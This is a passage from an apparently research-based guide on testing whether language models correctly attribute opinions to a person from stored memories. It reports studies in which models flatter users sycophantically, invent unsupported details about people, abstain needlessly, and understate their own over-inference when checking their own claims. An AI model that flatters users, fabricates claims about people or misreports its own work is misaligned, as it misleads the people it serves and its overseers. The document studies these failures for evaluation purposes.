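The corrected share is also sensitive to errors in the rates, because the denominator, 0.35, is small. If the tester put *q*<sub>0</sub> at 0.30 instead of 0.40, the corrected share would be 30%, and at 0.50 it would be 61%. If the tester estimated the rates from 200 known answers, half of them agreements, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives an uncertainty of about 15 points either way, no matter how many more statements the model answered. The share of agreement in 200 of the people's own answers, chosen at random, would be uncertain by only 7 points, so with a model this weak it would be better to use those answers directly.

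Correcting an estimate with error rates measured on other people can make it worse. Suppose Karim also accepts half of the statements, but he states his objections more plainly, so the model recognises 60% of his disagreements. It attributes agreement to 67.5% of the statements. Correcting this with Rosa's rates gives 21%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind in real data. For one judge marking biology answers, the denominator in the correction was 0.09 when the answers came from one model and 0.38 when they came from another.

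### Does a model lean towards "yes"?

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. By one estimate, the effect is around 10%. If Rosa were a real person, the views she stated may include some acquiescence, and an accurate attribution would then include it too.

Early chatbots also seemed to agree too readily. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used a questionnaire in which agreeing with some items indicates a trait and agreeing with others indicates its opposite. The average person agrees about equally with both kinds of item. On a five-point scale, the chatbots agreed with both kinds more than a balanced respondent would. On a measure of this excess agreement, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 each scored 1.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was not statistically significant.

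The largest study, Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that models leaned towards the word "no" rather than "yes" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun put more than 37,975 question variations to five models across the three languages. The questions were about legal texts, for example whether a contract clause was valid. In one version the model chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

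The English counts support only part of that conclusion. Each model answered 3,394 questions in each version:

| Model | Chose the first named option | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,918 |

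All five models accepted the first option less often when asked whether they agreed with it than when they chose between two named options. This is evidence against a general tendency to agree. However, the first option was always listed first, so a preference for whatever comes first could have raised the numbers in the first column.

The "disagree" version doesn't show a lean to "no", however. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of the last two questions, for a total of 3,394. GPT-4o comes very close with 3,335, but the other four models total between 4,076 and 4,414, so they said "yes" too often. Braun reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing how often a model answered "no" in the "disagree" version, an answer that accepts the first option, with how often it chose the second option when both were named.

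These models seem to have no general tendency to say "yes", and their answers seem to change a great deal with the wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* likewise found that some models lean strongly to "yes" and others strongly to "no". None of these studies tested what models say another person would think, so they don't measure whether models attribute too much agreement to others.

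### Siding with the user

Memory can make a model more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and had a model summarise each student's conversations in a memory profile. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong.

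Adding the memory profile raised the share of sycophantic replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. For the first three models, the raw conversations had a much smaller effect, of 2 to 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have mattered more than the facts about the student. Even conversations with nothing about the student in them raised the share by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout.

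The study also tested whether models mirror a user's political views. Students rated from 1 to 4 how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference. The explanations came closer to a student's views, by a quarter to half a point, only when the model could accurately infer those views. A model therefore has to infer a user's views to mirror them, although it can flatter a user it knows little about.

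The effect of sycophancy on attribution depends on whether the person described is also the user. On a platform such as Habermolt, where agents speak for their users, they are the same person. When Karim asks about Rosa, he is the user, so the pressure to agree comes from his opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) rewrote a user's "I believe" as a third person's belief and found that models agree more with the first-person version. A prompt about Rosa should therefore be less exposed to sycophancy than one in which she speaks for herself.

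The tone of the prompt can affect agreement even more. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with opposing stances on the same topics 93% of the time when the prompt gave it the role of a casual friend, 5% under a neutral prompt, and 2% in the role of an expert.

### Where over-agreement could come from

One possible cause is that a model treats any memory on the same topic as a sign of support. A search by meaning will retrieve M1, Rosa's remark that turbines spoil the bay, for S2 because both are about turbines, even though M1 points to disagreement. A model that reads the prompt carelessly might register only that Rosa cares about turbines.

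This is conjecture, but there is evidence that models rely heavily on whatever in a description matches the topic. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When they removed the most influential attribute, the next one took over on 13 of the 15 questions. This doesn't show that the models got the direction wrong, and an attribute that signals opposition should push the answer towards disagreement. A tester could check by adding a memory that mentions the topic without taking a side, such as Rosa watching a programme about turbines. If the model then attributes agreement with S2 to her more often, it is treating her attention to the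 topic as a sign that she agrees.

The wording of the statements is another possible cause. People who write statements for a survey or a debate usually try to make them sound reasonable, and a model may rate them that way. *People will agree what I think* (2024) found that models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, tended to predict that other people would agree with the option the models themselves favoured. Together, these two tendencies would lead a model to predict too much agreement, though no study here tests the combination. A high rate of agreement can still be correct. Rosa, for example, probably would accept that the town should consult residents before it builds anything.

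#### Trained agreeableness

Developers train models to be helpful and polite, and models can carry these habits into the people they portray. Researchers have measured this, though in related tasks. In the virtual town of 2023, the café owner Isabella received many suggestions for her party that didn't fit her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading, and rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well each performance fitted the character's traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between well-meaning characters with flaws and selfish ones.

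A character's own personality can add to the effect. Shah and Mishra (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found that more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic in 9 of 13 small open-weight models. If Rosa's profile calls her warm and easy-going, a model might make her accept statements she would reject, even though she can be pleasant to her neighbours and still have strong views about the bay.

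The closest measurement with real people comes from sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A model received each customer's profile and the conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the simulated messages were 0.40 points too keen for these customers and only 0.09 points too keen for the eventual buyers.

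Even a perfect forecaster would produce some of the gap between the two groups, because nobody can tell from half a conversation exactly who will buy. It would make non-buyers seem a little too keen and buyers not keen enough. But the simulation didn't make either group seem less keen than it was, so it was also biased towards engagement. When Chen told the model that the customer might be uninterested or impatient, the average error fell to a fifth of what it had been, while the gap between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem. But the instruction may instead have removed most of the bias, leaving a gap that came from not knowing who would buy.

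Newer models often err in the opposite direction. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had models write the user's next message. The table shows how often the user pushed back:

| Model playing the user | After a challenge: real users | After a challenge: model | After an endorsement: real users | After an endorsement: model |
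|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% | 27.1% | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% | 33.8% | 7.9% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% | 50.0% | 9.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% | 43.4% | 9.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 7.1% |

When playing users, four of the five models were more argumentative than the real users. For GPT-6 Luna, whether the assistant's position was correct best predicted pushback. When the assistant endorsed a wrong claim, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, while real users did so 12.2% of the time. In one case, a user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, refuted it.

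This suggests that the model's own judgement of what is true, and not just its politeness, carries over into the people it portrays. Such a model would attribute too much agreement with statements it rates as true and too little with statements it rates as false. If Rosa's neighbour Ines believes that turbines make people ill, the model may wrongly report that she doesn't. A test made up only of sensible statements would show too much agreement, while a test of common misconceptions could show too little.

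#### Forced choices

A format that allows only "agree" or "disagree" can make a model predict too much agreement. Suppose a model correctly estimates that Rosa has a 60% chance of accepting each of 100 statements. If it must give the likelier answer each time, it will predict agreement on all 100, though she would be expected to accept only about 60. The same effect could explain the near-universal answers in Pew's test. The format adds agreement only when the estimates are mostly above 50%; if they were all 40%, the model would never predict agreement. Asking for probabilities avoids the problem, as does letting the model abstain when it has no evidence, provided it can recognise those cases.

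### Asking about the opposite statement

A tester can check for a bias toward agreement by asking about each statement and its negation. For S2, the negation is that no more turbines should be built on the coast.

| S2 | Its negation | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | A consistent view in favour |
| Disagree | Agree | A consistent view against |
| Agree | Agree | A lean towards agreeing, or a misread negation |
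| Disagree | Disagree | A lean towards disagreeing, no evidence, or statements that aren't exact opposites |

If a question is worded in only one direction, a tendency to agree can't be distinguished from a real opinion. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), the twins expressed much less distrust of health care than people did, and the largest differences were on two items where agreement counts as trust. This could reflect greater trust in doctors or a tendency to agree.

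If the model reports probabilities, the tester can measure the size of the lean. Let *p*<sub>pos</sub> be the probability of agreement with the statement and *p*<sub>neg</sub> the probability of agreement with its negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses the average of |*p*<sub>pos</sub> + *p*<sub>neg</sub> − 1|, which is zero when each pair of probabilities sums to 1. Without the absolute value, the sign shows the direction of the lean. If a model gives 0.8 for S2 and 0.5 for its negation, the result is +0.3, a lean towards agreeing.

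Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, average the first answer with one minus the second. For S2 this gives (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. If the lean is equally strong in both wordings, it cancels out.

A consistent pair of answers doesn't show that the attribution is right. A model that attributes support for turbines to every left-wing voter might give 0.8 for S2 and 0.2 for its negation. The two answers add up to 1, but both are wrong about Rosa.

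A model can also give an inconsistent pair of answers without leaning toward agreement or disagreement. Dong and colleagues asked simulated readers whether a policy permits something and, separately, whether it prohibits it. In one example, the policy says students can't use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. The policy doesn't address this, so a reader may reasonably answer "no" to both questions. Similarly, a model with no evidence about Rosa's view of votes at 16 might reject both S3 and its negation because it has no other way to report the lack of evidence. Averaging turns both "agree, agree" and "disagree, disagree" into 0.5, so the tester should keep the separate answers.

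Negated questions can also be ambiguous. A "yes" to "Don't you agree that more turbines should be built?" could mean that more should be built or that the speaker doesn't agree. Braun criticises an earlier study of acquiescence for using questions like this. Some paired questions aren't true opposites. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?", but someone who thinks women should have more rights would answer "no" to both without contradiction.

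Even exact negations are harder to judge. In *NegT2IBench*, human annotators agreed with one another less about negated statements (59.7) than about positive ones (73.3). The models that judged the images did worse still when the question itself was negated. That task used pictures, but a model could also misread a negated opinion, and the result would look like a lean. For S2, the tester can avoid the word "not" by writing the negation as "The number of turbines on the coast should stay the same or fall." Anyone with a definite view of how many turbines there should be would then agree with either S2 or this statement, but not both.

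## Can the model tell when the record does not settle the question?

For S3 ("The voting age should be 16"), the supported answer is that Rosa's record gives no basis for a judgement. A model can give that answer only if the format includes it and the model can tell that it fits S3 but not S1 or S2.

A model can abstain too rarely or too often. If it never abstains, it attributes to Rosa a view on votes at 16 that she may not hold. If it abstains too readily, it will also decline to answer S2, on building more turbines, because her remark about the bay (M1) doesn't settle the matter completely.

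### Facts with no bearing on the question

A description of a person can be true and detailed and still not help predict whether they would agree with a particular statement. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this persona sparsity. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in guessing what that person likes to drink. A longer profile helps only if the added facts are relevant, and whoever writes it seldom knows which questions will come up.

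Persona sparsity is a matter of degree. Suppose Rosa votes for a left-wing party and has never said whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote. If 60% of left-wing voters in her town think they should, her party makes her slightly more likely than not to agree. If 95% do, guessing "agree" is fairly safe, even though she still hasn't given her own view.

An attribution can therefore be likely to be right even when nothing in the memory store supports it. Someone forecasting a local referendum can reasonably use the 95%, but that figure describes Rosa's party, so it can't be used to report what she thinks. A confidence score measures how likely the attribution is to be right, and a "no basis" option is meant to show when the memory store doesn't support it.

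### Asking for a certainty score

The 2024 study tested whether models can notice persona sparsity themselves. A model received a profile and two options, picked the one that the person had chosen or written, and rated its certainty from 1 to 100. The strongest model was GPT-4 (the appendix lists a GPT-4o version from May 2024). The four datasets posed quite different problems:

| Dataset | What the model had to identify | GPT-4 with the profile | Without the profile |
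|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two replies the person wrote | 94.6% | not tested |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot responses the person preferred | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two survey answers the person gave | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | Which of two reactions to a news article the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

(The paper labels the comparison without profiles as Command R+'s, but the scores with profiles beside it are identical to GPT-4's.)

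The Reddit task is easy because the right reply often reveals a fact in the profile, so Dong and colleagues doubt that it measures personalisation. OpinionQA, which consists of questions from Pew surveys, is the closest to saying what a described person would agree with. Its profiles listed ten facts, including age, religion, party, ideology and income, but these raised accuracy by only six points.

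The prompt defined the certainty scale by evidence. A score of 20 or less meant that the profile offered little or none, and a score above 80 meant that it gave direct and explicit evidence. With the threshold for high certainty set at 80, the four models produced these results on OpinionQA:

| Model | Share of answers with high certainty | Accuracy, high certainty | Accuracy, low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
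| GPT-4 | 16% | 80% (385 of 480) | 60% (1,526 of 2,535) |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 71% (964 of 1,366) | 57% (928 of 1,640) |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 57% (1,641 of 2,890) | 57% (58 of 102) |
| Command R+ | under 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 62% (1,856 of 3,013) |

Keeping only GPT-4's high-certainty answers raises accuracy from 63% to 80%, but it leaves five cases in six without an answer. The filter removes 1,009 of the 1,104 wrong answers but also 1,526 of the 1,911 right ones. The same threshold is useless for GPT-3.5, where nearly every answer was high-certainty, and for Command R+, where almost none were. Anyone using such a filter has to set the threshold separately for each model.

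GPT-4 gave fewer high-certainty answers when the profile contained less information. On OpinionQA, the number fell from 480 to 239 when the profile included only education, location and ethnicity, and to 10 when it included only religion. Of those 10 answers, 4 were right.

In PRISM, however, GPT-4 was highly certain in 120 cases with the full profile and in 92 with a single fact, and it was about equally accurate (90% and 88%). One of the two chatbot responses was often plainly better, so GPT-4 could be certain of the choice while knowing almost nothing about the person. Similarly, high certainty that Rosa supports public buses might mean only that nearly everyone does. Comparing the high-certainty answers with the most common answer to the same questions would settle this, but the study doesn't do so.

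#### A tie is a different answer

In a separate test on PRISM and Empathetic Conversation, the models could also answer that the person would rate both options about equally, but they rarely did. GPT-4's accuracy on Empathetic Conversation fell from 59.1% to 41.7%, partly because about a fifth of the cases now counted as ties. Dong and colleagues conclude that certainty scores are more practical than a tie option because the user can adjust the threshold.

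A reader could take the middle of an agreement scale to mean either "tie" or "no basis". "Tie" is a claim that the person has no strong preference, which can be wrong, while "no basis" means only that the record doesn't settle the question.

#### Human judges with the same profiles

The low scores could mean that GPT-4 used the profiles poorly or that the profiles contained too little information. To find out, Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to 30 US crowd workers with the same instructions, with three workers answering each case. The workers' majority answer was right in 63.3% of cases, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 59.6% for individual workers.

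This suggests that the profiles were the main limit, although people and models may also share mistaken stereotypes. The paper adds that GPT-4 surpasses people when certain, at 79% compared with 71%. That comparison rests on 48 answers from GPT-4 and 42 from the crowd, too few to show a difference.

Models newer than GPT-4 have also struggled to judge what a particular person would like. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 researchers who used a literature-search tool that adapts to its user. The users found 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. Language-model judges never predicted those ratings better than always guessing the more common one would.

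### Calibration and coverage

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. To measure this, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

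$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that a small model with 8 billion parameters was poorly calibrated when predicting what individual Luxembourgish users would "like" online. Its average confidence was about 74%, but it was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. The calibration error was 0.20.

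Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score would nearly remove that error, but the scores would still be of little use for deciding when to abstain. The model's average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones well. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that separation, since a model that always reported 53.6% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would give right and wrong answers the same score.

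Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, and it raises accuracy on the remaining answers if the confidence scores are informative. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was 63% accurate at full coverage and 80% accurate at 16% coverage. If a system can abstain, its accuracy is incomplete without its coverage, because almost any system can look accurate by answering only the easiest questions.

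A program can get a confidence score by asking the model for a number, as in the 2024 study, or by reading the probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that these measure different things, because the probability of a piece of text isn't the probability that the answer is correct. Which works better depends on the model, the task and how the model is asked. The paper also evaluates how accurate the scores are separately from how useful they are for deciding which answers to review, because improving one may not improve the other.

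### Invented details in open-ended writing

Asking a model for a certainty score prompts it to consider the evidence. Many assistants use what they have stored about a person without being asked how sure they are. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models go beyond the record in this setting, which they call over-inference. Their benchmark, MirageBench, appeared in August 2026.

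It has 150 invented people. Each has a full profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts, such as "I work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle." Using these, it performs six writing tasks:

- write the person's dating profile
- plan a weekend in a city that is new to them
- write a letter recommending them for a job
- choose a $100 birthday present
- describe their home
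- say what stresses them most

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted every claim about the person from the results and sorted the claims into four classes. Rosa's memory store also has three entries, so the classes are easy to apply to her:

| Class | Definition | Example for Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | She thinks turbines spoil the bay |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | She wants buses to stay public |
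| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | She wants votes at 16, like others in her party |
| Fabricated | Has no support | She goes to every council meeting |

The last two classes count as over-inference even if the claim happens to match the hidden profile, because the model never saw that part and was guessing.

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models and collected 143,616 claims. Over-inference ranged from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The rate was 35.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. On average, 26% of a model's claims were grounded, 31% were fabricated and 11% were stereotypes. All 12 models are weaker than the best models of December 2026, but the small gap between the strongest and the weakest suggests that greater ability alone doesn't remove the problem.

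Over-inference varied more by task than by model. It was 27% for birthday presents, which a model can choose from a stated hobby, and 58% for descriptions of the home, which the three facts usually didn't cover.

#### People who don't fit the stereotype

A third of the invented people fit common expectations of their job or group, a third defy them (such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds), and a third are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the people who fit expectations and 37.0% for those who defy them, and all 12 models had a higher rate for the people who fit.

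The result for neutral people was 43.9%, close to the figure for people who fit the stereotype, so a typical description hardly increased over-inference. Unusual facts reduced it, probably because they give a model fewer familiar patterns to complete. If so, Rosa's remark about the turbines, besides answering S2, could make a model less ready to assume that she shares her party's other views, although the benchmark didn't test opinions of this kind.

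#### Models checking their own claims

After each task, the model listed the claims in its own text and sorted them into the same four classes. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Over-inference by its own count | Over-inference by the judge's count | How well its own count ranked its responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
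| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Models with lower self-reported over-inference tended to over-infer more. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two counts was −0.60. With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.90 to +0.06), and there may be no inverse relationship. Much of the correlation also depends on two older or smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and it weakens to −0.33 without them. These results give no reason to choose one model over another because its self-reported rate is low.

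Self-checks were more useful for comparing responses from a single model. The last column gives the chance that the model's own count was higher for a response with above-median over-inference than for one below the median. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. Some of this may come from differences between tasks, since a model could score above 0.5 just by giving higher counts for descriptions of homes than for advice on presents.

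Asking directly for inferences gave much better results. When the models had to list what they could infer from the three facts, mark each item as stated or inferred, and explain it, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. The models seem able to stay close to the evidence when asked what it supports. A letter of recommendation makes this harder, because it has to praise specific achievements whether or not the writer knows of any.

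The 35% to 49% range therefore doesn't estimate how often models would invent a view for Rosa. A question about S3 names one claim, which is easier to check than a page of free writing, but the question also prompts the model to answer. The scoring was also strict. If a model planning a weekend away wrote that the person was planning a trip, the judge counted this as unsupported. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 95% of them about whether the claim was over-inference.

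Invented details can also get into the memory store. In a small pilot with two of the invented people, models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless the user contradicted them, so the total is weak evidence about other systems. But the pilot shows a weakness in any rule that allows an answer whenever the store supports one. If an earlier guess that Rosa wants votes at 16 is in the store, S3 will appear to have evidence. Each entry therefore needs a label showing whether the person stated it or a model inferred it, and inferred entries need independent checking.

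### Wording a "no basis" option

The privacy study *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) gave a model the option not to infer an answer. Simulated users talked with an assistant over 80 sessions, and the model then inferred 24 personal attributes, such as income and marital status, from summaries of the conversations. It had to choose the most likely value for each attribute, but the prompt included this exception: "If the information gives you no basis for an item, answer 'undetermined'."

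The four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) seldom chose to abstain. When users could speak freely, the models abstained on 3% to 7% of attributes, and 53% to 68% of their answers were right. When a filter stopped users from revealing even indirect clues, the models still abstained on only 10% to 15% of attributes, although their accuracy fell to between 49% and 57%.

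One result suggests that the models filled gaps in the record with the usual answer. In some runs, a filter stopped users from stating their attributes. When insurance had come up in those runs and the user hadn't declined to discuss it, the models later identified 90% of insured users correctly but only 27% of uninsured ones. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the record gave no basis for an answer, since real clues can mislead.

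The option can also make models abstain when a question has a definite answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every conclusion in the main test had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, DeepSeek V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, because the models treated that word as a way to abstain.

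With the "Unknown" option removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the answerable questions they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but declined to. The result only partly supports this, because guessing alone would score 50%. A model that could solve 32% of these questions and guessed the rest would also score 66%, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. The models did choose "Unknown" much more often when the premises left the conclusion open, and larger models abstained unnecessarily less often.

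These studies suggest a few features for the wording. It should tie abstention to the record, distinguish "no basis" from a neutral opinion, and say what to do with weak evidence. Because the models in MirageBench did better when they had to explain their inferences, it also makes sense to ask for the evidence first. For Rosa, the instructions could be:

> List the numbered entries that bear on the statement, and note whether each one points towards agreement or disagreement. Then answer "agree", "disagree", "neutral" or "no basis". Use "neutral" only if an entry suggests that Rosa has no strong view. Use "no basis" if no entry bears on the statement, even if people like her usually hold a view. If the evidence is weak, choose the better-supported answer and give the probability that it is right.

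A program can enforce part of this rule. *REMORA* (2026), a memory assistant, declines to answer if retrieval finds nothing similar enough to the question, or if the retrieved records don't entail the answer. This suits questions about past events, such as when a doctor's appointment was. Applied strictly to opinions, this check would rule out almost every question, including S1 and S2, since neither the petition nor the remark about the bay entails an answer. For attribution, the test should be whether an entry makes one answer clearly more likely, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

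### Scoring abstentions

If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Even if it estimates only a 51% chance that Rosa supports votes at 16, its best answer is "agree". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this kind of grading, which most benchmarks use, encourages models to guess. It proposes stating in the prompt how confident a model should be before it answers.

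A penalty for wrong answers sets that level. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect to gain from answering if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets *k* at 4, so answering pays only above 80% confidence. GPT-4's results on OpinionQA show how much the choice of penalty matters:

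| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer all 3,015 cases | Answer only the 480 high-certainty cases | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,911 | 385 | 0 |
| 1 | 807 | 290 | 0 |
| 2 | −297 | 195 | 0 |
| 4 | −2,505 | 5 | 0 |

Filtering is the best of these policies only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 1.5 and 4 times the credit for a right one. With a lower penalty it is better to answer everything, and with a higher one it is better to answer nothing. The tester should therefore base the penalty on how much harm a wrong attribution would do in the intended use, and set it before seeing the results.

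Penalties still leave two problems. A system that always abstains scores zero, which can be higher than the score of a system that attempts answers. A lucky guess on S3 also earns a full point even though nothing in the record supports it.

Scoring supported and unsupported statements separately avoids both. *REMORA* makes a similar distinction by counting refusals when the memory exists separately from fabrications when it doesn't. Before the test, people read the memory store and mark which statements it supports an answer to. For those, the tester counts how often the system gives the supported answer. For the rest, the tester counts how often it abstains. Some invented results show how this works:

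| System | Supported statements answered correctly | Unsupported statements where it abstained | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstains selectively | 70% | 75% | 70% |

As with agreements and disagreements, taking the lower figure stops a system from scoring well by always doing the same thing.

If the answers are free text, someone also has to decide which ones count as abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts expressions of high uncertainty as well as a plain "I don't know". Under that rule, "Rosa would probably agree, though she has never mentioned it" might count as an abstention, even though a reader would think she agrees. A separate field for "no basis" avoids this ambiguity.

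The tester can create unsupported statements by deleting evidence. With M1 in the store, the supported answer to S2 is "disagree". Without it, nothing in the store is about turbines, and the system should change its answer to "no basis". Since the statement stays the same, its difficulty or popularity can't explain a change in the answer. *MemFail* (2026) uses an easier version of this test, asking about a person who has no records in the store. A system that answers such a question about Karim with Rosa's opinions has failed at the more basic step of matching records to the right person.

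## How well does the method work for invented characters?

Nobody can ask an invented character what they think, so the tester has to rely on what the author wrote or the character has said. Characters built for a test usually also have a specification in which the designer lists their traits, values or opinions.

These sources can conflict. Suppose the designer of a simulated Rosa wrote that she supports her party's energy policy, but during the simulation a language model had her say that turbines spoil the bay. The remark could reflect a view she has developed or be a mistake by the model. The supported answer to S2, on building more turbines, is "agree" if the specification takes priority and "disagree" if later remarks override it. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any attributions, and the rule should also cover characters who lie, joke or change their minds. *ArcANE*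 (2026) handles change by dividing the story of a character from a novel into phases, each with its own expected response.

Some questions have no answer, like S3 on votes at 16, and others have an answer the character couldn't know. *Staying In Character* (2026) puts questions to Dr Seward, a character in *Dracula*. He can say where his escaped patient went, because he saw him go there. But he can't know whom his friend Lucy decided to imitate, because she wrote that only in her private diary. The correct response is that he doesn't know, even though the novel contains the answer.

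### Choices in novels

A novel offers something close to a held-out view, because the author has already written what the character does next. Xu, Wang and colleagues used this in *Character is Destiny* (2024) to build LifeChoice, a test with 1,462 decisions from 388 novels. In one example, Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is living as a respected mayor under a new identity when a court is about to convict another man in his place. The model has to choose between staying silent, helping the man escape, looking for a legal loophole and confessing, which is what Valjean does in the novel.

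GPT-4 found the decisions in literary experts' analyses and wrote the questions and wrong options. Ten students removed the weak ones. The right answers come from the plots, so they don't depend on a model's idea of the character.

The novels were too long for most prompts of the time, so the models received a description of the character and some retrieved passages. The best method first found the episodes in the description relevant to the question, then used them to search the text. With this method, GPT-4 chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using only a description by literary experts gave 55.2%, and using passages retrieved by meaning gave 35.7%.

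Three students also answered questions about six novels they had never heard of:

| Information about the character | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Description and retrieved passages | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| Description and passages found through it | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Full text before the decision | not tested | 92.0% |

Xu and colleagues use the 92% to argue that models have much room to improve. But the students scored 17 points lower when they had only the extracts, so most of the 24-point gap between them and GPT-4 comes from what the extracts left out. The sample also included only three to five characters per novel.

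GPT-4 reached 96.9% when the prompt included the character's motive, but that figure is weak evidence that it can reason from motives. The motive listed for Valjean includes his decision to turn himself in, which is the answer.

#### Books the model has read

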